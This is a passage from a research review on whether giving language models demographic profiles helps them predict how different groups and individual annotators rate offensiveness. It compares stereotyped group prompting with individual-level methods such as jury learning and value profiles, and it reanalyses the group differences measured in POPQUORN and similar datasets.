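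Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different prompt, in which an interviewer asks the model about itself and the model states its race or gender in the first person. The loss for Black annotators grew slightly, but the gains for White annotators and for men disappeared. The average effect in instruction-tuned models became negative for all 16 groups.

### Which way the profile pushes

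To find out why, Occhipinti and colleagues compared how far each group's ratings were from the average with how far the profile shifted the models' ratings. The offensiveness results, on a scale from 0 to 1, are as follows.

| Profile | Measured group deviation | Shift in instruction-tuned models | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
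| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
| Black woman | +0.061 | +0.104 | +0.011 |
| Black man | +0.061 | +0.063 | −0.011 |

Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 above the average, but the Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080, about 50% more. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the profile for women raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models rated the comments as if women take more offence than men, which was not true of these annotators.

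A worse match with a group's ratings does not prove that a model is stereotyping the group. In the row for Black men, instruction-tuned models shifted their ratings by almost exactly the right amount, but the match still got worse. This can happen when a model's ratings are too high before it receives a profile. Suppose the baseline is 0.20, Black men's mean is 0.26 and the model predicts 0.30 for everyone. A correct shift of 0.06 raises the prediction to 0.36 and the error from 0.04 to 0.10.

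A higher score also doesn't show that a model has captured how a group differs from the average. Base models rated offensiveness too high, and most profiles lowered those ratings, which improved the match whether or not the group differed from the average. The models rated politeness too low, at 0.38 against a human mean of 0.58. Profiles mostly raised these ratings, which improved the match, although only five of the 11 profiles moved the models in the direction the group actually differed.

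Subtracting one profile's shift from another's removes any shift common to both. Black annotators' mean rating was 0.070 above White annotators'. With the profiles, the difference was 0.075 in base models and 0.106 in instruction-tuned ones. Women's mean rating was 0.003 below men's, but with the profiles it was 0.018 above in base models and 0.043 above in instruction-tuned ones. On this measure, base models reproduced the average racial difference well. Instruction-tuned models exaggerated it and added a gender difference absent from the human ratings.

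This comparison is better evidence of stereotyping than the scores, and it suggests that much of the problem comes from instruction tuning rather than the original training text. But it covers only averages over 1,500 comments, and a model could get the average difference between two groups right while still being wrong about which comments they disagree on.

The evidence is also firmer for gender than for race. Black annotators gave about 12% of POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, so there were probably about 30 of them. If annotators' personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average for 30 people has a standard error of 0.027, about as large as the gap between the measured 0.052 and the predicted 0.080. For about 130 women, the standard error is 0.013, and the gap of 0.036 is nearly three times that.

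### Adding more traits

A fuller description might make a profile less stereotyped, since a 60-year-old Black woman with a graduate degree is a more specific person than "a Black person". Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested this in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*. They tried every combination of the available traits on five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and averaged the results over three phrasings of the prompt. They measured agreement with human labels using weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

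The toxicity data came from Kumar and colleagues and had eight traits, including religion, politics and LGBTQ status. The offensiveness data came from POPQUORN and had five.

| Model | Toxicity: no profile | Toxicity: best profile | Toxicity: all eight traits | Offensiveness: no profile | Offensiveness: race only | Offensiveness: all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.230 | 0.271 | 0.231 | 0.248 | 0.167 | 0.175 |
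| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.275 | 0.299 | 0.258 | 0.186 | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.157 | 0.294 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.256 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.100 | below 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.101 | 0.085 | 0.087 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.276 | 0.323 | 0.271 | 0.243 | 0.234 | 0.223 |

On toxicity, four of the five models agreed most with human labels when the profile had one to three traits. Gemma did best with religion alone, while Llama, Qwen and Mistral did best with LGBTQ status and one or two other traits. The full set of traits was never the best profile, although it still helped Qwen.

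Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared the best three-trait profile with the full eight-trait profile, which overstates the harm of adding detail. Eight traits can form 56 sets of three but only one set of eight, and the best of 56 results will tend to beat a single result by luck alone.

The offensiveness results do not have this weakness. Five traits can be combined into 31 profiles, and for Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek, none of these did better than giving the model no profile, even though testing so many gave more chances for one to do better by luck. Race was the only trait that significantly improved any model, and it did so only for Qwen. Mistral's best profile combined race, education and occupation, but it raised kappa only from 0.243 to 0.246.

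Qwen's improvement could be consistent with the finding that racial profiles hurt predictions for Black annotators. Kamruzzaman and colleagues scored all annotators together, and about 75% of the offensiveness ratings came from White people. The race prompt therefore usually named White people, the group that profiles helped in the main test by Occhipinti and colleagues. Overall agreement could rise even if predictions for Black annotators got worse.

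Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that naming a trait helps a model predict offence when the groups it separates react to the same words. They trained a simple classifier on the human ratings and found that words that raised men's offensiveness ratings tended to lower women's, with a correlation of −0.32. They think this conflict makes gender hard for a model to use. Yet a prompt names only one gender at a time, so a model that had learned how each gender reacts would have no conflict to resolve. The poor results for gender may mean that the models have not learned which words men and women react to differently.

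Some models' predictions hardly change when they are given a reader's profile. In *Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection*, Draetta, Lo and colleagues gave five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters profiles covering every combination of gender, race and political leaning. Neither the models' labels nor their explanations changed much. The problem was that these models read the posts poorly, rather than that they stereotyped the reader. Even without a profile, they called too many posts offensive, and they often could not tell a slur used as an insult from one used jokingly or reclaimed by the group it targets. The prompt also contained four worked examples on which all annotators had agreed, which may have encouraged the models to treat each post as having one correct label.

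### Why a model might describe a group from the outside

One explanation for stereotyped answers comes from *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024). Online text rarely states who wrote it, and when a phrase such as "a blind person" appears, the writer may well be somebody else describing blind people. A model that learns from such text will associate the phrase with what others write about the group rather than with what its members write about immigration, films or anything else.

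To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, took on each identity and answered the same questions. The researchers used six measures of similarity to determine whether the models' answers were more like those of real members or those of the imitators.

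When asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, models answering as a person with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to imitators' than to group members' in 18 of 24 comparisons. The count was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people, so the pattern is not confined to disadvantaged groups. White people seldom mention being White, and other people may write much of the text that does. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote that a person with impaired vision could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border, as if impaired vision were the main influence on that person's politics.

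The same study found no such effect in judgments of toxicity. Participants of different races explained whether they found three messages toxic, and the models' answers barely changed with the racial identity in the prompt. Three messages are too few to rule out the effect in toxicity ratings generally. Still, the evidence that models imitate outsiders comes from questions about identity and politics, and it does not by itself explain why a profile for women raises offensiveness ratings.

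Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that the models gave less varied answers than the people they were imitating. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Non-binary personas repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while real non-binary participants described different pronouns and experiences. If predictions of offence were similarly uniform, they would hide disagreement within a group, and a text that outrages a tenth of readers would look the same as one that bothers nobody.

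They attribute the flattening to the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely answer. That part of the argument is doubtful, because the standard training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs. If 70% of people answer yes, the loss is lower when the model gives yes a probability of 0.7 than when it gives yes a probability of 1. Instruction tuning, which narrows the spread of answers, is a more likely cause.

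An exaggerated persona can also crowd out the subject it is supposed to discuss. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call this caricature and measured it in GPT-4. They first checked that a classifier could tell a persona's comments from those of an unspecified "person". They then placed the comments on an axis running from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, and calculated:

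exaggeration = (a − t) ÷ (p − t)

Here a is the position of the persona's comments on the topic, t is the position of an unspecified person's comments on it, and p is the position of the persona's comments when the prompt gives no topic. A score of 0 means the persona writes about the topic as an unspecified person would, and a score of 1 means the persona writes as it does when given no topic. For example, when GPT-4 posted about computers as a non-binary person, it wrote mostly about identity.

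In simulated forum posts, non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores, and men and women had the lowest. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. A request to rate one particular comment is very specific, so offence prediction may produce less caricature than open-ended writing does.

A low caricature score does not rule out stereotypes, though. Cheng and colleagues found low scores for women's personas, but they also found that when GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no topic given, it produced a delighted review of a new vacuum cleaner. The profile for women also caused one of the clearest false shifts in the offensiveness ratings.

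### Whether better prompts or models would fix it

The problem may not be permanent. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson got answers closer to those of real Black participants by replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, since names appear next to a person's own writing more often than labels do. The improvement was incomplete and had exceptions, and names indicate little about disability or most other traits. Raising GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more random, led it to produce nonsense before its answers became as diverse in meaning as people's.

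Larger models have not yet solved the problem. In the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, larger instruction-tuned models matched human ratings better (a correlation of 0.85), but across all 23 models, size had almost no correlation with the benefit of adding a profile (0.016). Ministral, a 14-billion-parameter model, had one of the worst results on offensiveness, with its match falling by 0.080 on average when it received a profile. The 0.016 correlation is based on the average benefit over all groups, so it cannot show whether larger models do less harm to predictions for Black annotators. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the study did not test the most capable commercial models.

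Models that reason before answering respond more strongly to a profile. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, Pihulski and Kocoń (2025) asked several models to judge about 300 tweets from the 2020 US election as four political characters, ranging from far right to progressive left. With DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which both reason at length, the correlation between the far-right and progressive characters' verdicts ranged from −0.37 to 0.01. With DeepSeek-V3, a large model that does not reason first, the verdicts of every pair of characters had a correlation of at least 0.41.

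These results show that reasoning models can play different characters, but not that the characters resemble real voters. Pihulski and Kocoń did not compare the models' verdicts with human ratings, and an accurate model and one that caricatured voters would both produce sharply different characters. The profiles also contained part of the answer. For instance, the moderate conservative was described as someone who might find vulgar or conspiratorial tweets offensive even when they came from the right.

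Better training is a more promising remedy. Each base model in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues had an instruction-tuned counterpart, and only the tuned versions lost accuracy for women and for Black and Asian annotators. If tuning introduced the problem, a different kind of tuning might avoid it. Going back to base models would not help much in practice, because without a profile they are 0.077 behind the tuned ones, and they gain only 0.014 on average from having one. Developers could also train models on text or ratings linked to the identities of the people who produced them, a case that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson explicitly exclude from their argument.

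However, adding profiles reduced the error for group means in the experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues described earlier. The two findings are compatible if the gains came mainly from large groups or from groups that differ strongly from the baseline, because the average error across groups can fall while predictions for some of them get worse.

Settling the question would take new human ratings of texts that the models have not seen in training. Each text would need many raters from every group. On a scale from 0 to 1, POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the difference between two groups of 100 raters has a standard error of about 0.04 for a single text. That is nearly as large as the measured deviation for Black annotators, so the test would also need several hundred texts. Each model would rate every text with the correct profile, a random profile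 and no profile, in several phrasings. The random profile would show whether any extra wording improves the predictions.

For each group, researchers could then fit a line across the texts:

measured deviation = a + b × predicted deviation

An accurate model would have a near 0 and b near 1. If the model's profile of a group exaggerated real differences by half, b would be about 0.67. If the profile shifted predictions in a way unrelated to which texts the group really differs on, b would be near 0, and any constant shift in one direction would appear in a. Finding b near 1 for both Black women and White men in a current commercial model would refute the stereotype position for that model, while finding b near 0 would confirm it.

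## The case for modelling individuals instead of demographic groups

An accurate group average can be a poor guide to any one member's view. White annotators are on average more likely to label African-American Vernacular English as toxic, but Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* that this need not be true of every White annotator. Social scientists call the mistake of inferring a person's view from a group average the ecological fallacy. Researchers who favour modelling individuals avoid it by predicting a person's reactions from information about that person, such as past ratings, survey answers or stated values.

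Suppose 40% of a group are sensitive readers who object to 90% of borderline comments, and the other 60% are tolerant readers who object to 5%. The group's average objection rate is 39%. A model that predicts 0.39 for everyone has an expected squared error of 0.24 on a single rating, while a model given each reader's type has an error of 0.06. One past rating can be strong evidence of a reader's type, because a reader who objected to an earlier borderline comment has a 92% chance of being sensitive.

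Modelling individuals improves predictions by accounting for part of the residual in the formula for a rating. Past ratings can only predict the part that stays stable from one rating to the next, so the case for modelling individuals depends on that part being large compared with the group deviations.

### Predicting every rater

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built an early system that predicts each annotator's ratings separately, so that moderators could choose whose judgement counts instead of accepting the majority's by default. Their model represents a comment, an annotator and the annotator's demographic groups as lists of numbers. A language model trained on tweets produces the list for the comment. A network of the kind used to predict customers' film ratings then combines the lists to predict a toxicity rating from 0 to 4. The group numbers let the model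 use ratings from similar people when it has few from an annotator, and the annotator's own numbers capture how that person differs from those groups.

A moderator chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws matching annotators at random, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median of their averages, so a few badly predicted jurors have little effect. The moderator can also vary the jury's makeup by comment, for example by adding women when a tweet mentions #MeToo, or ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict.

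Gordon and colleagues asked 18 Discord and Reddit moderators to design juries, and could analyse the results from 16 of them. The proportion of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of annotators. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, and those comments were more divisive than the rest. But the juries' verdicts also came from a different model, so some might have differed from the classifier's even with the original mix of annotators.

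In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) removed the need for a moderator to pick the jury, because they worried that the moderator might not recognise whom a comment attacks. One of their models predicts an annotator's rating from the comment and a few sentences about the annotator. These sentences give the person's demographic traits and survey answers, such as which kinds of sites they use and whether they think toxic comments are a problem. A second model predicts which group the comment targets, and the system reports the predicted ratings of annotators who belong to that group. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the second model identified exactly the right target groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81%.

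Both systems used the ratings from Kumar and colleagues, so their errors can be roughly compared. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual individual ratings.

| Information given to the model | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Text and demographic traits | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Text, traits and annotator identifier | 0.61 | 0.85 |
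| Text, traits and survey answers | not tested | 0.69 |

In jury learning, adding demographic traits cut the error by 0.09, and adding the individual annotator's identity cut it by another 0.20. Fleisig and colleagues used traits and survey answers together, which reduced the error by 22% when predicting individual ratings and by 33% when predicting the variance among a comment's annotators. The error in predicting the average rating from annotators in the target group also fell by 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59.

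Annotator identifiers improved predictions for Gordon and colleagues but worsened them for Fleisig and colleagues. Gordon and colleagues' method, jury learning, gives each annotator a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. Fleisig and colleagues put an arbitrary ID in front of the text, and they suspect that their small language model could not make use of it.

### Whether demographic traits add anything

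Gordon and colleagues tested whether a person's own ratings add information beyond demographics. In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues used 5,002 of the same annotators to test the reverse, whether demographics add information beyond a person's own ratings. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on about 22 ratings per person. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they trained a third version with the annotators shuffled among the groups.

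The layers shared within each demographic group made no significant difference once the model had learned from each person's own ratings. For women's ratings, the model's macro F1 score was 62.2 without gender layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with layers assigned at random. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 100 and weights toxic and non-toxic verdicts equally.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with a more capable model. They combined five datasets on offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and chatbot safety, with 147,648 ratings from 2,614 annotators. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 to predict each rating from one of four inputs: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with an identifier for the annotator, such as "unique identifier 42"; or all of these together. They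 trained the model 30 times on each type of input, from different random starting points, to separate small effects from chance.

They also split the data in two ways. In one test, the model predicted how annotators it had seen in training would rate new texts. In the other, it predicted the ratings of annotators it had not seen.

| Information added to the text | Gain for known annotators | Gain for new annotators |
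|---|---|---|
| Demographic traits | Small but consistent | Negligible |
| Identifier | Much larger | Negligible |
| Both | About the same as the identifier alone | Negligible |

Unlike an annotator's identifier, demographic traits should improve predictions for people who weren't in the training data, if the model has learned how women or older people tend to rate texts. But they improved predictions only for annotators who were in the training data, which suggests that the model was using the traits to identify individuals.

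To test whether models use demographic traits to recognise individual annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who had the most common combinations. Including the traits improved predictions mainly for the annotators with unique combinations and gave no consistent gain for the others. Individuals are easy to recognise this way in small datasets. In POPQUORN, for example, the 262 annotators who rated offensiveness have 177 different combinations of gender, race, age, occupation and education.

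The same problem may affect the results of Fleisig and colleagues. They split their data by comment, so the model could have seen a test annotator's other ratings in training. More than 91% of the distinct combinations of traits and survey answers belonged to a single annotator. Some of the 22% improvement may therefore come from recognising individuals rather than from learning how a certain kind of person reacts.

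The 2025 results also complicate Fleisig and colleagues' explanation of why their identifiers failed. Identifiers written as text worked well with Llama 3, but that model is about 65 times larger than the one Fleisig and colleagues used. It also had at least 40 ratings per annotator on average, compared with about 20 for their model, so either difference could explain the better result.

Llama 3 also predicted the spread of ratings on divisive texts most accurately when its input included annotator identifiers. In four of the five datasets, it did almost as well on these texts as on the ones people agreed about. In the fifth, which covered offensiveness, divisive texts remained harder to predict.

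### A weak signal can still matter for groups

Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that demographic effects on ratings may be small, so the failure does not necessarily mean that language models cannot learn them. They also scored only individual predictions, where large prediction errors can hide a real group deviation. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in both trained and prompted models. Adding demographic profiles slightly lowered the trained models' balanced accuracy for individuals, from 0.583 to 0.580, but reduced the mean squared error for group means from 0.198 to 0.179.

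Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, did find that demographic traits helped slightly in predicting the verdicts of new people. They used the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, in which 11,143 annotators rated about 50,000 comments, and tested models only on annotators and comments that had not appeared in training. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the percentage of the time that a model ranks a randomly chosen hateful verdict above a randomly chosen non-hateful one. Random guessing scores 50. Adding traits to trained models raised the score by at most 0.6 points.

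Annotators' demographic traits helped more when the model was trained on clear-cut comments and tested on divisive ones. In one such split, real traits raised the score from 64.7 to 66.0, while traits shuffled among annotators lowered it to 64.5, so the gain came from the link between traits and ratings. In a split without this pattern, real traits made no difference. Cai and Zafarani therefore designed a model that first predicts from the text alone, then uses demographics to adjust the prediction mainly when that first prediction is uncertain.

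These results suggest that demographics contain some general information about offence but are little help in predicting what one person will find offensive. A few dozen of a reader's own ratings would be far more useful for filtering comments for that reader than their age and race.

### Describing a person in words

An identifier contains no information about why a person objects to a text. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a value profile, which describes in ordinary language the values that might explain a person's ratings. One language model writes the profile from some of the person's ratings. A second model uses the profile to estimate the probability of each possible rating for a new text. Sorensen and colleagues trained only the second model, using half of the raters, and tested it on the other half.

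The researchers judged each kind of information by how much it raised the probability a model gave to people's actual answers. Suppose a model gives each actual answer a probability of 0.50 when it sees only the text, and 0.60 when it also sees the person's past ratings. The log loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability) falls from 0.69 to 0.51. A profile that preserved 70% of this reduction in log loss would raise the probability from 0.50 to about 0.57.

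Across four large datasets, a person's past ratings improved predictions most, and the best value profiles preserved more than 70% of that benefit. Demographics generally added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology made them more informative than value profiles. Combining value profiles with demographics generally gave the best predictions.

Changing a profile also changed the predictions in ways that made sense. Sorensen and colleagues gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted probabilities and asked it to match them. Gemini matched them correctly about 96% of the time, both for DICES and for the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues. However, these were the easiest cases, because Sorensen's team had selected the pairs of profiles with the most different predictions.

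Sorensen and colleagues then sorted raters into clusters, each with a single shared profile. On DICES, two clusters preserved 60% of the information in the raters' past ratings and predicted ratings better than country groupings did. One cluster's profile included a "high tolerance for offensive language" and the other's a "strong reaction to overt negativity". With four clusters, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups. Clustering worked less well on the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues, where people's objections were harder to sort into a few types.

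The DICES result suggests that much of what a rater's past ratings show in that dataset is how strict the rater is. Gordon and colleagues cite a similar finding for the Kumar data, where shifting a classifier's scores up or down by a fixed amount for each annotator made its predictions for individuals far more accurate. Such a shift requires no understanding of a person's values. The shift may also partly reflect how people use a rating scale, since someone who rarely chooses the highest rating may be just as offended as someone who often does.

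With more ratings per person, researchers can look for finer differences. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes models of individual DICES-350 annotators, each fitted to one person's overall safety labels. The models use readable features, such as whether the user asks for advice or the chatbot asks a follow-up question, so researchers can see which features are associated with each annotator's verdicts. The study also found that demographic groups differed systematically in their safety priorities.

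### Models that learn which traits matter

Other researchers think earlier models failed to benefit from demographics because they used them crudely. In *Learning Who Disagrees*, Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) built a network called DiADEM that learns a weight for each demographic trait. They trained it to predict both individual annotators' ratings and how much annotators disagree about each text. On DICES, its predictions of disagreement had a correlation of 0.75 with actual disagreement. Shetty and colleagues found that it correctly predicted 73% of individual ratings on DICES and 76% on VOICED, a dataset about political offence. It outperformed both prompted language models and other neural networks.

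Race and age received the largest weights in both datasets. This could mean that they influence ratings more than other traits, or that they help the model recognise particular annotators, as in the experiments with Llama 3. A correlation of 0.75 does not show which explanation is right, because a model can learn which texts are divisive without knowing who will be on each side. The most useful weights may also depend on the task. In a competition on predicting disagreement, Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (*McMaster at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025) found that combining traits improved predictions on four tasks, but that a single trait sometimes did best.

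Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, used a different design, called DEM-MoE, which contains several small networks known as experts. For each prediction, a router uses the text, the annotator's identity and the annotator's traits to select two or three experts, and the model combines their outputs. Different experts can therefore specialise in the judgements of different kinds of people, although the model doesn't assign any expert to a group in advance. After training, some had specialised, including one that focused on the politeness ratings of women and of people who had not finished high school.

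DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic category on the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues, and for every category except race on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. It did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model on DICES, where Xu and colleagues found that traits predicted ratings only weakly. The model also receives each annotator's individual identity, so these results don't show how much the demographic information helped. In the offensiveness test, 92% of the annotators had appeared in the training data. The toxicity result is better evidence that the design works for new people, because only 40% of the annotators in that test had appeared in training.

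Xu and colleagues also tried to fill gaps in the data with artificial ratings from demographic prompting. On offensiveness, the best of four models had an average error of 0.78 points, barely better than the 0.82 from always predicting the dataset's average rating. On politeness, its error was 0.93, worse than the 0.85 from predicting the average. Adding artificial ratings to the training data still improved DEM-MoE on offensiveness and chatbot safety, but not on ratings of how doctors talk to patients, which depend heavily on personal experience. Xu and colleagues say that artificial ratings should never replace those of real and diverse people.

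### What the approach needs from people

Modelling individuals requires information that many users of these predictions don't have. A platform can learn from the comments a member hides or reports, but an advertiser addressing strangers has no such history. Sorensen and colleagues' method can handle a new person without retraining the model, but it still needs some of that person's ratings or a profile the person has written. In their experiments, a profile summarised about 200 ratings on average for DICES and about 20 for the toxicity data, and they did not determine how few ratings would be enough.

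A short questionnaire might replace the ratings. Fleisig and colleagues found that an annotator's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem predicted individual ratings as well as the full set of demographic traits did. It is less certain which questions to ask, because most models trained with a single fact about the annotator did worse than the model that saw only the text. Adding gender, for instance, raised the error from 0.88 to 1.0. Irrelevant information should not raise the error that much, so unstable training may explain some of the differences between questions.

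Individual predictions can also be averaged to estimate a group mean, as in jury learning. This avoids treating the group as uniform, but the result depends on which annotators are in the pool. The jury-learning test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men. If those men are unusual, the average will be wrong for the wider group, even if the model predicts each of them well. The system does not fill a jury when too few annotators match the description, and instead prompts the moderator to collect more data.

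Privacy is a harder problem, because modelling individuals requires a record of what each person objects to. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover annotators' views or private traits such as sexual orientation. They suggest warning annotators and exploring differential privacy, a set of techniques that add random noise to limit what a model reveals about any one person. Fleisig and colleagues propose asking about online habits instead of sensitive traits, which is less intrusive, but a detailed set of answers can still identify someone. A record of what upsets a person could also help others persuade or provoke them.

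Value profiles make a model's inferences about a person visible, but those inferences may be wrong. The same ratings may be consistent with several sets of values, and the model that writes the profile may choose the wrong one. Sorensen and colleagues reply that people could correct their profiles or write their own, which they can't do with a list of numbers inside a network. Several people could also share a cluster's profile instead of each needing their own. Sorensen and colleagues also argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by traits they did not choose. This argument is much stronger for a profile that its subject has approved than for one inferred without their knowledge.

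Demographic information would still be needed even if individual predictions improved. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they usually agree, and that their views may diverge on particular topics. Sorensen and colleagues recommend collecting demographic data to check whether a system works equally well for everyone. In jury learning, a moderator who wants women to hold half the seats has to know which annotators are women.

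## How much offence follows demographic lines

Human ratings of offensiveness differ between demographic groups, but the differences are small compared with those between individuals, and researchers sometimes disagree about them even when they analyse the same data. Group differences matter here because if every group reacted to a text in the same way, one prediction would serve for all of them, and adding a demographic profile to the prompt could only make that prediction less accurate.

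### Group differences in POPQUORN

Sun and colleagues calculated average offensiveness ratings for the comments in POPQUORN, on a scale from 1 to 5. Black annotators averaged 2.096, Asian annotators 1.906 and White annotators 1.865. The 0.23-point gap between Black and White annotators is about 30% of the standard deviation between comments. Black annotators rated only 1,003 of the 1,500 comments, so the averages don't cover exactly the same set.

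Pei and Jurgens avoided that problem with a regression that adjusts for how offensive each comment is. They found a gap of 0.29 points between Black and White annotators and 0.59 points between Black and Hispanic annotators, the widest racial gap. The widest age gap was 0.49 points, between annotators aged 60 to 64 and those aged 25 to 29. Education made no significant difference.

Their regression treats every rating as independent evidence about a group, but each annotator rated about 50 comments, so a few strict people can make their whole group look strict. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the ratings with a model that gives each annotator a personal level of strictness, and found that no demographic trait had a clear effect of its own.

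The groups may still differ. Maurer and colleagues tested many possible effects at once, using a method that shrinks small or uncertain ones toward zero, and they call their approach conservative. The standard error of the average for about 30 Black annotators is 0.11 points on this scale, by the earlier estimate. The gap of 0.23 is about twice that, so a real difference is likely, but its size is uncertain.

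Smaller gaps are even less reliable, and the results for gender differ across three analyses of POPQUORN. Sun and colleagues report averages in which women rate comments 0.013 points higher than men. Pei and Jurgens's regression puts women 0.022 points lower, a difference that is not statistically significant. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, used 1,000 of the 13,036 ratings and found that men averaged 1.77 and women 1.58, a significant difference (p = 0.0099).

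If men and women do not differ in the full dataset, a random sample of 1,000 ratings would show a gap this large about 1% of the time. The sample may also have included many ratings from a few unusual people. Someone with only those 1,000 ratings would fault a model for missing a gender difference that the full dataset doesn't contain.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a similar analysis of tweet labels, which also allows for differences among annotators and among tweets. The tweets were the main source of variation, and the annotator's gender had no significant effect.

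### Differences that depend on the text

Groups can disagree about particular texts even when the average gap between their ratings is near zero. Older annotators gave higher ratings overall, but not to the comment "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" In the sample that Mehrotra and colleagues used, annotators under 30 gave it the highest rating, while most of those aged 50 and over gave it the lowest. Only a handful of people rated the comment, so this example doesn't establish a pattern.

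Maurer and colleagues looked for such patterns systematically by testing whether annotators' traits interact with the wording of a text. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. In the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, older people gave lower ratings than younger ones among the most conservative annotators, but higher ratings among the most liberal. Because these age differences run in opposite directions, a model given only an annotator's age could learn almost nothing from them.

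Interactions are also easy to find by accident. In the same dataset, Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to slang and misspellings. Maurer and colleagues traced this to the fact that texts full of such words happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

Researchers split D3CODE's 4,309 annotators into two random halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately, to see how many effects would hold up with new annotators. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. The importance people place on protecting others from harm, which is not a demographic trait, was the only personal characteristic with a clear effect of its own in both halves.

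### How much of the disagreement demographics explain

Wang and colleagues measured how much of the disagreement about a text each demographic trait explains. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. They also found that pairs of annotators agreed on 63–71% of their verdicts overall, depending on the dataset, and that sharing a demographic group raised agreement by at most 3.1 percentage points.

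These small figures are compatible with group differences large enough to matter. If 30% of annotators object to a text, the yes-or-no ratings have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and 6.2% of that is 0.013. The square root is 0.11, so the share of a typical group that objects would be about 11 percentage points above or below 30%. The same calculation gives about 7 points for POPQUORN and 6 for DICES. These are upper limits, since they use the most informative trait in each dataset.

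Agreement rates make group differences look small for the same reason. If two groups are the same size, the extra agreement within groups equals the square of the gap between their means. An extra 3.1 points of agreement therefore corresponds to a gap of about 18 points, because 0.176² = 0.031. So a trait can be nearly useless for predicting one person's verdict and still separate two groups by enough to matter to an advertiser or a moderator.

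*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, by Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), gives another reason to be wary of simple demographic comparisons. They combined five datasets, totalling 219,359 ratings, and had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash label the texts without any profile. They then tried to explain why the models matched some annotators' labels more than others.

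Alipour and colleagues found that gender, ethnicity and the choice of dataset explained almost nothing, with a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means the predictors don't help. The pseudo-R² rose to 0.213 when they added four factors: how much annotators disagreed about the text, how sensitive the annotator was compared with others who rated it, how closely the annotator agreed with members of the same group, and the label the annotator chose.

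Part of that increase was inevitable. When annotators split evenly between two labels, a model's single label can match at most half of them, so more disagreement about a text leads to more mismatches. The analysis also explains only whether a model agrees with a person, not why the person gave that rating.

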